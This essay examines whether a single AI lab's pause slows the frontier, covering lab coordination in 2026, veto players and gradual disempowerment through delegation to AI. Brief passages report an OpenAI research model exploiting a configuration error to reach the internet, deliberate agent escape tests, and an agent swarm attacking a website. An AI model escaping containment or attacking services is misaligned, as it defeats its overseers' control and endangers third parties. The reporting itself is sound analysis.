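A typical lone pause, with a delay of seven weeks, would be hard to detect on Epoch AI's index. Epoch estimates that the index's best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about two points every seven weeks. Epoch's 90 percent confidence interval for a single model, OpenAI's o1, is almost three points wide. The effect of a pause could grow if progress speeds up. WPXI reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, recently found that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

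### A company's own risks

A company has much more control over the accidents its own systems cause. In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training. The pause could have delayed the frontier by 11 days at most, but the repairs were useful whatever OpenAI's rivals did.

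Suppose each of five companies has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a disaster this year. The chance of at least one disaster is 9.6 percent. If one company uses a pause to halve its own risk, that chance falls to 8.7 percent, even if no rival follows. But the benefit disappears if the pause sends customers to a less careful rival and raises that rival's risk from 2 to 3 percent.

"If we don't build it, somebody else will" may therefore be a fair answer to a question about when a capability will arrive, but it is a poor one if the question is whether the company's own model is secure.

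### Whether rivals followed in 2026

One developer's pause would matter much more if it led others to pause. Companies discussed this all year, and in June Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development. Fudan University reports that Anthropic thought a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a joint one, and wanted any pause to be verifiable and to cover laboratories in several countries. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) remarks that a pause by competitors would also be convenient for a company that still has revenue coming in.

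Staff at the frontier companies also applied pressure by circulating an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The AI Daily Brief quotes its claim that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace". According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, the letter asks for government support for an international effort to develop those tools, which falls some way short of asking for a pause. A commentator quoted by thezvi in *The Pacing of the Frontier* compares pausing to pressing the brakes, and pacing to not fitting a rocket engine to the car. The letter did not commit any company to a later date.

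On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with the same access as an employee. Next, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators, because the other steps require other parties.

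Berkowitz reports that the four biggest laboratories responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed on the need "to pace the frontier" and supported independent evaluators, according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits OpenAI with making the same commitment as Anthropic but finds that the evaluators haven't received the full access both companies promised.

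Delays to models are a harder test, because they cost more than an endorsement.

| Company | What it held back | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Mythos model, from February to June | Its lead shrank, by Amodei's account |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, for 11 days to 1 October | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, from November to at least January | Google released several Gemini 4 models, the last on 18 November |

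The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) confirms the date OpenAI resumed training. The details of Anthropic's Mythos and Opus models come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. It quotes Amodei as saying that holding Mythos back probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The information on Google's releases comes from a less reliable source, Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which counts four models since mid-October.

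The releases show that a pause at one company doesn't stop new models from reaching the market, but not that rivals took advantage of the pause. Anthropic must have trained Opus 5.5 well before OpenAI paused, and Google's models were probably also well advanced by November. A better test would be whether a rival changed the start date of a training run after hearing about a pause, but companies rarely publish those dates.

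Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next model on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants it to slow down. WPXI reports that he considers six weeks substantial and will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with safety progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it in research to make later models more capable.

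UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that continuing smaller-scale research at Anthropic will make up for part of the delay. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees are due to follow, so the delay changes what staff work on as well as the schedule.

A few hours later, OpenAI published the essay *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and also defends competition as a source of progress and a check on concentrated power. The essay offers common standards, and NDTV Profit's summary of it, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), mentions no new pause to match Anthropic's. OpenAI does point to its September pause, which it says came at a "real competitive cost".

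The record so far suggests that restraint spreads quickly only when it requires little sacrifice. Even the apparent imitation may have another cause. All the companies had read about the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July. OpenAI paused after an incident of its own, and Anthropic says it acted proactively. Neither company says it paused because the other did.

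Amodei still thinks a company can influence its rivals by example, through what he calls a race to the top. Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field. Thezvi objects that a company that races to set an example also gives its rivals a reason to race.

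### Pauses that nobody can check

Rivals can't respond to a pause they don't believe in. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. Anthropic had already told investors, in a prospectus filed on 26 October, that it had put off pretraining for more than a month. This is some evidence for the delay, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But rivals can't tell from the prospectus whether the next delay is real.

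OpenAI also says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards, NDTV Profit reports. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, pledges stopped predicting behaviour when players gained from others' contributions whether or not they contributed themselves. A company is in that position if it would profit from continuing to train while its rivals pause. This is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key step for verifying any promise about pace.

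Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence of what restraint costs a developer. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, which hardly suggests that investors expected a loss. However, Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so much of the rise may have been unrelated to the delay. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

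### If an agreement needs every signature

Suppose five developers are considering a joint pause, and each of one company's four rivals will pause with a probability of 0.5, independently of the others. If all five must take part, the company is pivotal only when all four rivals pause, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. If three are enough, the company is pivotal when exactly two rivals pause, which has a probability of 6 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.38.

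| Chance that each rival pauses | Pivotal if all five are needed | Pivotal if four are needed | Pivotal if three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.05 |

When all five companies are needed, any one of them can wreck the agreement by refusing, but none can make it succeed alone. If each of the others pauses with probability 0.5, a company's own pause would be wasted 94 percent of the time. A self-interested company should then pause unconditionally only if a successful pause is worth at least 16 times what it would lose by pausing. At a probability of 0.9, a successful pause need be worth only about one and a half times that loss.

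The companies' decisions are unlikely to be independent, since they face the same government and read the same incident reports. Suppose there is an even chance that the political climate favours a pause, and that each rival pauses with probability 0.9 if it does and 0.1 if it doesn't. The average is still 0.5. If all five companies are needed, the chance of being pivotal rises from 0.06 to 0.33, because the other four are much more likely to pause together. If three are enough, it falls from 0.38 to 0.05, because the rivals seldom split evenly. An adviser who treats the companies as independent could therefore overestimate or underestimate the chance that one company's decision is pivotal.

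A company may also make its rivals more likely to pause by committing first. If its commitment raised each rival's chance of pausing from 0.5 to 0.6, the chance that all four would join would rise from 6 to 13 percent. The pause would still probably fail, so the company has a reason to make its commitment conditional on the others joining, as with a refundable pledge.

How many companies an agreement needs depends on how long it is meant to hold back the frontier. In the example with A, B and C, A and B can secure a 10-week delay by themselves, but a 20-week delay also needs C. An agreement among American companies alone could probably hold for four months, the smallest gap between American and Chinese models since 2023. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels. If Chinese developers were their usual distance behind and didn't slow down,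 they would catch up after about seven months, so a delay of a year or two needs either their cooperation or some means of slowing them.

Success is harder when more companies must join. If five Chinese companies also had to join, and each of the ten had a 90 percent chance of joining, one company's chance of being pivotal would fall from 66 to 39 percent.

Under the White House accord, by contrast, each company's compliance adds something by itself, as in the linear fund. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the signers agreed in December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor at Google is useful even if Meta never hires one, so a company can't excuse its own failure by pointing to another's.

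### Governments and chip suppliers

If five companies each had a 90 percent chance of pausing voluntarily, and decided independently, all five would pause only 59 percent of the time. A government could replace those five decisions with one by passing an enforceable law that binds them all. Amodei now argues for such a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. In that respect, restraint resembles the cases behind the unilateralist's curse, in which one actor is enough to cause the harm.

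Under his proposal, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The law would also require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. A single 90-day wait would end well before Chinese developers caught up, if the gap stayed above four months. Three waits in a row could add up to nine months, longer than the average gap. The real delay would be shorter, because companies could keep using older models in the meantime.

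The US government may also be a veto player in a voluntary agreement. Amodei writes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support. If he is right, five willing companies couldn't coordinate in these ways on their own. That support is uncertain. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list President Trump's resistance among the obstacles, along with profit and foreign competition. AI Futures Project suggests that it may be good to start with US regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement.

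If a pause were to last longer than one country's lead in AI over the other, the American and Chinese governments would each have a veto over it, like Hume's two neighbours who had to drain their meadow together. But the neighbours could see whether each other was digging, while neither government can easily see inside the other's data centres.

Controlling chip supply could make Chinese participation less necessary. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote in January 2026 that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and he wants to keep it from buying them abroad. Diario TI reports that he would also restrict Chinese use of data centres in other countries. But Chinese models have been only about seven months behind, so a long lag in chips doesn't produce an equally long lag in models.

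A chip supplier is a veto player over further progress only if its customers can't buy elsewhere. Nvidia alone probably can't block the whole frontier, because Google designs its own AI chips. A manufacturer that both companies depended on would have more power. Even then, refusing to supply new chips would take time to have an effect, because developers could keep training on the ones they already had. A supplier would also lose sales by refusing, so it has a reason to leave restraint to others.

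### Advice to a leader and to a follower

Each company's choice can matter even if a lone pause is futile, because joining an agreement and pausing alone are different decisions. An agreement is feasible when only five companies need to sign, and if it needs all five, any one of them can ruin it. But a company that pauses alone while its rivals are a few weeks behind can expect another company to reach the same capability soon.

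Suppose the leading company asks whether to delay its next model by six months. An honest adviser would say that the delay will probably set the frontier back by only weeks, or a few months at most, unless rivals slow down too, and that the events of 2026 give little reason to expect them to. If the company needs only six weeks to secure its model, a delay of that length may set the frontier back by most or all of the six weeks. The adviser should ask how the company would use the time, since work on its own security is useful whether or not rivals also slow down. The company should also consider the harm of a delay to people its model could help.

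The adviser could recommend that the company offer to pause for longer if the other developers join and outsiders can verify the pause. Mint's *People must remain in control of future* reports that OpenAI wants shared standards for a similar reason, so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage. The company shouldn't claim that such an offer has already slowed AI down.

A company in third place needs different advice. An adviser would be right to tell it that pausing alone would not delay the frontier at all. But if the two leaders then offered to pause on the condition that it paused too, its decision would determine whether the pause happened. The adviser would have to withdraw the earlier answer, even though nothing about the company itself had changed.

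## Delegation to AI by many separate actors

One of five developers might be able to ruin an agreement by refusing to sign it. Millions of firms, public offices and households decide how much work to hand over to AI systems, and few of them have that much influence. Most are closer in influence to one of the 1,000 players in the linear fund.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that such decisions could together lead humanity to lose its influence over the future, even if no AI system seizes power. In their account, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. An employer who needs workers has to pay them enough to live on, and a government that needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers has to keep enough of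 them willing to cooperate. Beliefs and customs have so far needed human followers, which limits the spread of ruinous ones.

If AI systems can do the work, that dependence weakens. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to rentier states, which live on income from oil or other resources and so need less from their citizens. Deliberate control weakens too, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer who doesn't need the strikers. Losses of influence in one area can then cause losses in another, for example when companies use their wealth to influence the law. In the worst case, people could become unable to get even what they need to survive.

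David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, accepts that bureaucracies and companies can disempower people without AI. But until now these institutions have had to keep some people "happy and healthy enough to actually run them", which has given those people some bargaining power.

Nobody has observed a society that doesn't need human work, so this is a forecast based on reasoning and partial comparisons. Rentier states are an imperfect comparison because they still need some of their citizens. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, which suggests that institutions built beforehand can survive when a state comes to depend less on its citizens.

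### Why each firm delegates

Suppose a service costs a firm 100 to provide with human staff and 80 with AI, and competition lowers the price as more firms delegate.

| Share of firms that delegate | Price | Profit with human staff | Profit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 5 | 25 |
| 25% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | 95 | −5 | 15 |
| 100% | 85 | −15 | 5 |

In every row, a firm earns 20 more if it delegates. Once more than a quarter of firms have delegated, those that keep their staff lose money, so restraint could put them out of business. Yet when every firm has delegated, each earns 5, the same as at the start. Customers pay 20 less, but the staff lose their jobs, and nobody's accounts include any loss of human influence over the economy.

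Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise firms in much the same way if they keep human oversight. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit, Duvenaud said investors would ask why they should fund human-run firms that are less competitive and return less.

If 10,000 such firms each employ 50 people, one firm that refuses to delegate to AI saves at most 50 of the 500,000 jobs. If it then loses three-fifths of its customers to automated rivals, it may save only 20. An adviser can truthfully tell the owner that refusing would be expensive and would hardly change how much the economy depends on people.

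As in the linear fund, a principal who cares about others may need different advice. Suppose 10 million households could each keep a human accountant for an extra $1,000 a year. If they all did, they would preserve public influence worth V a year to each household, with every accountant contributing equally. A selfish household should keep its accountant only if V exceeds $10 billion, but one that counts everyone equally should do so if V exceeds $1,000. Nobody has a reliable figure for V, but an adviser can report both break-even points and let the principal judge.

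### Would faithful advisers prevent it?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised an objection that Duvenaud admits the paper didn't directly address. He argues that once AI systems faithfully serve particular people or organisations, they will start working on this problem for them. In his view, this doesn't require people to be altruistic or even to cooperate. Shareholders want to keep control of their company, and voters of their government. Before accepting a new arrangement, they can ask an AI adviser where it will lead. If the answer is that they will lose their power, they can use their shares or votes to choose something else.

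*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical post, argues that people who own capital will still have a large income when wages disappear, and that people can respond to a gradual danger as it emerges.

This objection is strongest for principals who can decide what an institution does on their own. A founder with 60 percent of a company's votes can single-handedly keep it under human control, but a pensioner with a millionth of the shares can't. The post predicts that only a small fraction of people will own the capital, so its argument is a better reason to expect some people to keep power than to expect most people to.

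Duvenaud replies that even fully aligned personal representatives "won't necessarily be able to solve important collective action problems in our favor". He is unsure, and thinks it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. He imagines local governments in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, but the more sophisticated ones might instead rush to commit themselves first, and the others might reject a complicated deal for fear of losing out later.

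In another reply, Duvenaud says the main question is how much it costs to coordinate. If it is cheap, people may be fine, but if it is expensive, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". Suppose a rule requiring human control of certain decisions would be worth $1,000 to each of 10,000 firms, and would bind all of them once enough had signed a petition. If the number of other signatures is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9,999, one more signature has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being decisive, so it is worth ten cents to the firm that signs. A self-interested firm shouldn't sign if it would have to spend $100 on lawyers to check the terms, but it should if an AI representative can check them for five cents. Better advisers could therefore solve some problems just by making agreements cheap, even though each firm's influence remains tiny.

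The dispute also depends on whether human control sets an actor back once or every year. Suppose two companies start at the same size. One leaves every decision to AI and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 8 percent. The second company's share of their combined size falls from 50 to 41 percent after 20 years and to 14 percent after 100. If human control instead shrank it by a tenth just once, and both companies then grew at the same rate, it would keep 47 percent indefinitely. Optimists think an AI system could compete just as hard while deferring to people on how to use the gains. If so, the loss would be small or temporary. But if people must take days over decisions that a rival makes in seconds, the loss recurs with each decision.

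Companies and governments would also have AI advisers, and could afford more computing power for them. A person who sues a large company today faces better-paid lawyers, but those lawyers are still human, which limits the company's advantage. A company can also design its AI systems to pursue one aim, while the advisers of a million citizens would serve people with different aims. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless recommend developing AI delegates to represent people's interests, so the disagreement is about whether such delegates would be enough.

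On ownership, Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a valuable forest beside a city run by humans. Some of the monkeys have human representatives who argue for them sincerely. But the monkeys contribute little to the city's economy, and companies and the government keep bidding for the forest or taxing it. Eventually even monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then rent ruins them. This outcome depends on rents and taxes rising faster than the monkeys' income. If their investments grew as fast as the city's economy, they might keep up with the payments.

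### When one person's assistant gets in another's way

Faithfully helping one person can reduce someone else's influence. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated grids that contain a user, a bystander and an AI assistant. The user and the bystander each try to reach a goal, which reappears elsewhere once reached. The assistant can move boxes that block their paths, and it is rewarded in training only for increasing the user's empowerment.

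Empowerment measures how much knowing an agent's actions helps predict what will happen next. If a bystander picks at random between two doors that lead to different rooms, the choice determines where they end up, and their empowerment is one bit. If the assistant pushes a box in front of one door, so that the bystander ends up in the same room whichever door they try, their empowerment falls to zero. Yang and colleagues count a bystander as disempowered if the trained assistant leaves them with less empowerment over time than a reference assistant would, such as one that acts at random.

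This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in the same layout, and more capable assistants didn't always do more harm. The result is good evidence that an assistant can harm a bystander without malice or disobedience. It is only indirect evidence about society, because the bystander had no assistant and didn't adapt to the one that got in the way. Yang and colleagues say they did not analyse an equilibrium in which everyone responds to everyone else.

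If everyone had an assistant, each person would be both a user and a bystander. Suppose two people each gain 1 from their own assistant. If each also loses 0.5 because of the other person's assistant, both are better off than they would be with no assistants. If each loses 1.5, both are worse off, although neither would gain by giving up their own. We can't tell which case is more common just from how often harm occurs.

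### Where delegation might have a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether gradual disempowerment has thresholds or tipping points. If it has none, each act of restraint helps a little, as with the accountants. But what Kulveit and colleagues say about strikes suggests one place where a small step could make a large difference.

Suppose a plant has 100 jobs and can run as long as people or AI systems are doing at least 70 of them. A strike by 31 people stops the plant if AI can't take over their work at short notice.

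| Jobs done by AI | Human workers | Strikers needed | Share of workers who must strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 50 | 50 | 31 | 62% |
| 69 | 31 | 31 | 100% |
| 70 | 30 | No strike is enough | |

The first 69 replacements make a strike harder to organise but still possible. With 31 workers left, each is a veto player, and the next replacement ends their power to stop the plant. A manager who says that one more replacement changes nothing important may be right 69 times. This is also a problem for the view that people can respond as the danger emerges, because they may lose the means to do so before the damage is obvious.

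In a 100-member legislature where the threshold for passing a bill is 51 votes, a member has about an 8 percent chance of being decisive if each of the others is equally likely to vote either way. That is far higher than a citizen's chance of deciding a national election, and a law can bind every firm. In the service example, a law requiring all firms to keep their staff would leave each firm with a profit of 5, the same as if all had delegated, but customers would pay 20 more.

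Kulveit and colleagues propose laws requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but argue that one country achieves little by holding back alone. Foreign firms could sell the automated service for 85 and take the customers. So a national law is likely to work better for courts or local clinics than for services that people can easily buy from abroad.

A court can also make one decision for many organisations. A ruling that a human official must review every refusal of a welfare payment can change the practice of every welfare office. Bringing the case is a volunteer's dilemma, because only one claimant is needed but that claimant has to bear the cost and the risk.

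A professional body could similarly require a doctor to approve every prescription, so that no clinic would lose patients to a cheaper rival that had stopped using doctors. This would remove the competitive penalty that Kulveit and colleagues describe, though they don't present professional rules as decisive. But a rule that requires only a signature may not achieve much, because a doctor with ten seconds for each prescription keeps a job but exercises very little judgement.

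### Governments and model providers as large actors

Kulveit and colleagues also don't identify AI model providers, or governments in their role as employers, as decisive actors. The reason to think these actors might be decisive is their size.

Suppose workers keep their political influence as long as people do at least 40 percent of all work, and a government controls 20 percent of it. The government is pivotal if other employers leave people between 20 and 40 percent of all work. If that share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 80 percent, the government has a 25 percent chance of being pivotal. Under the same kind of assumption, a firm that controls 0.01 percent of the work has about a 1 in 10,000 chance. Nobody has shown that such a sharp threshold exists. If every job counted equally instead, the government would still have 2,000 times as much effect as the firm.

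A government also doesn't lose customers to a rival when it keeps human staff, although its taxpayers have to pay for them. But if most of its revenue comes from automated companies, it needs its citizens' support less. It could then be the actor most able to hold back from delegating to AI, but have little reason to.

A model provider can influence many users through its default settings. Suppose 100 million people use an assistant that makes important decisions for them, and the provider changes the default so that the assistant asks them first. If 5 percent of them make more of their own decisions as a result, one choice by the company has changed the behaviour of 5 million people. Users who dislike the questions can switch to another provider, so the change will last longer if the questions are only a small inconvenience. The large differences that Yang and colleagues found between objectives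 are some evidence that designers can reduce side effects, though only in simulated grids.

If the same model advises all 10,000 firms in the service market, it may correctly tell each owner that delegating is worth 20 per sale. The provider can predict that most owners will follow this advice, though no single owner can control whether they do. An honest answer could therefore include what will probably happen when the other firms act on the same advice, and whether a rule binding all of them is under discussion. An owner who would lose money by refusing alone might still want to support that rule.
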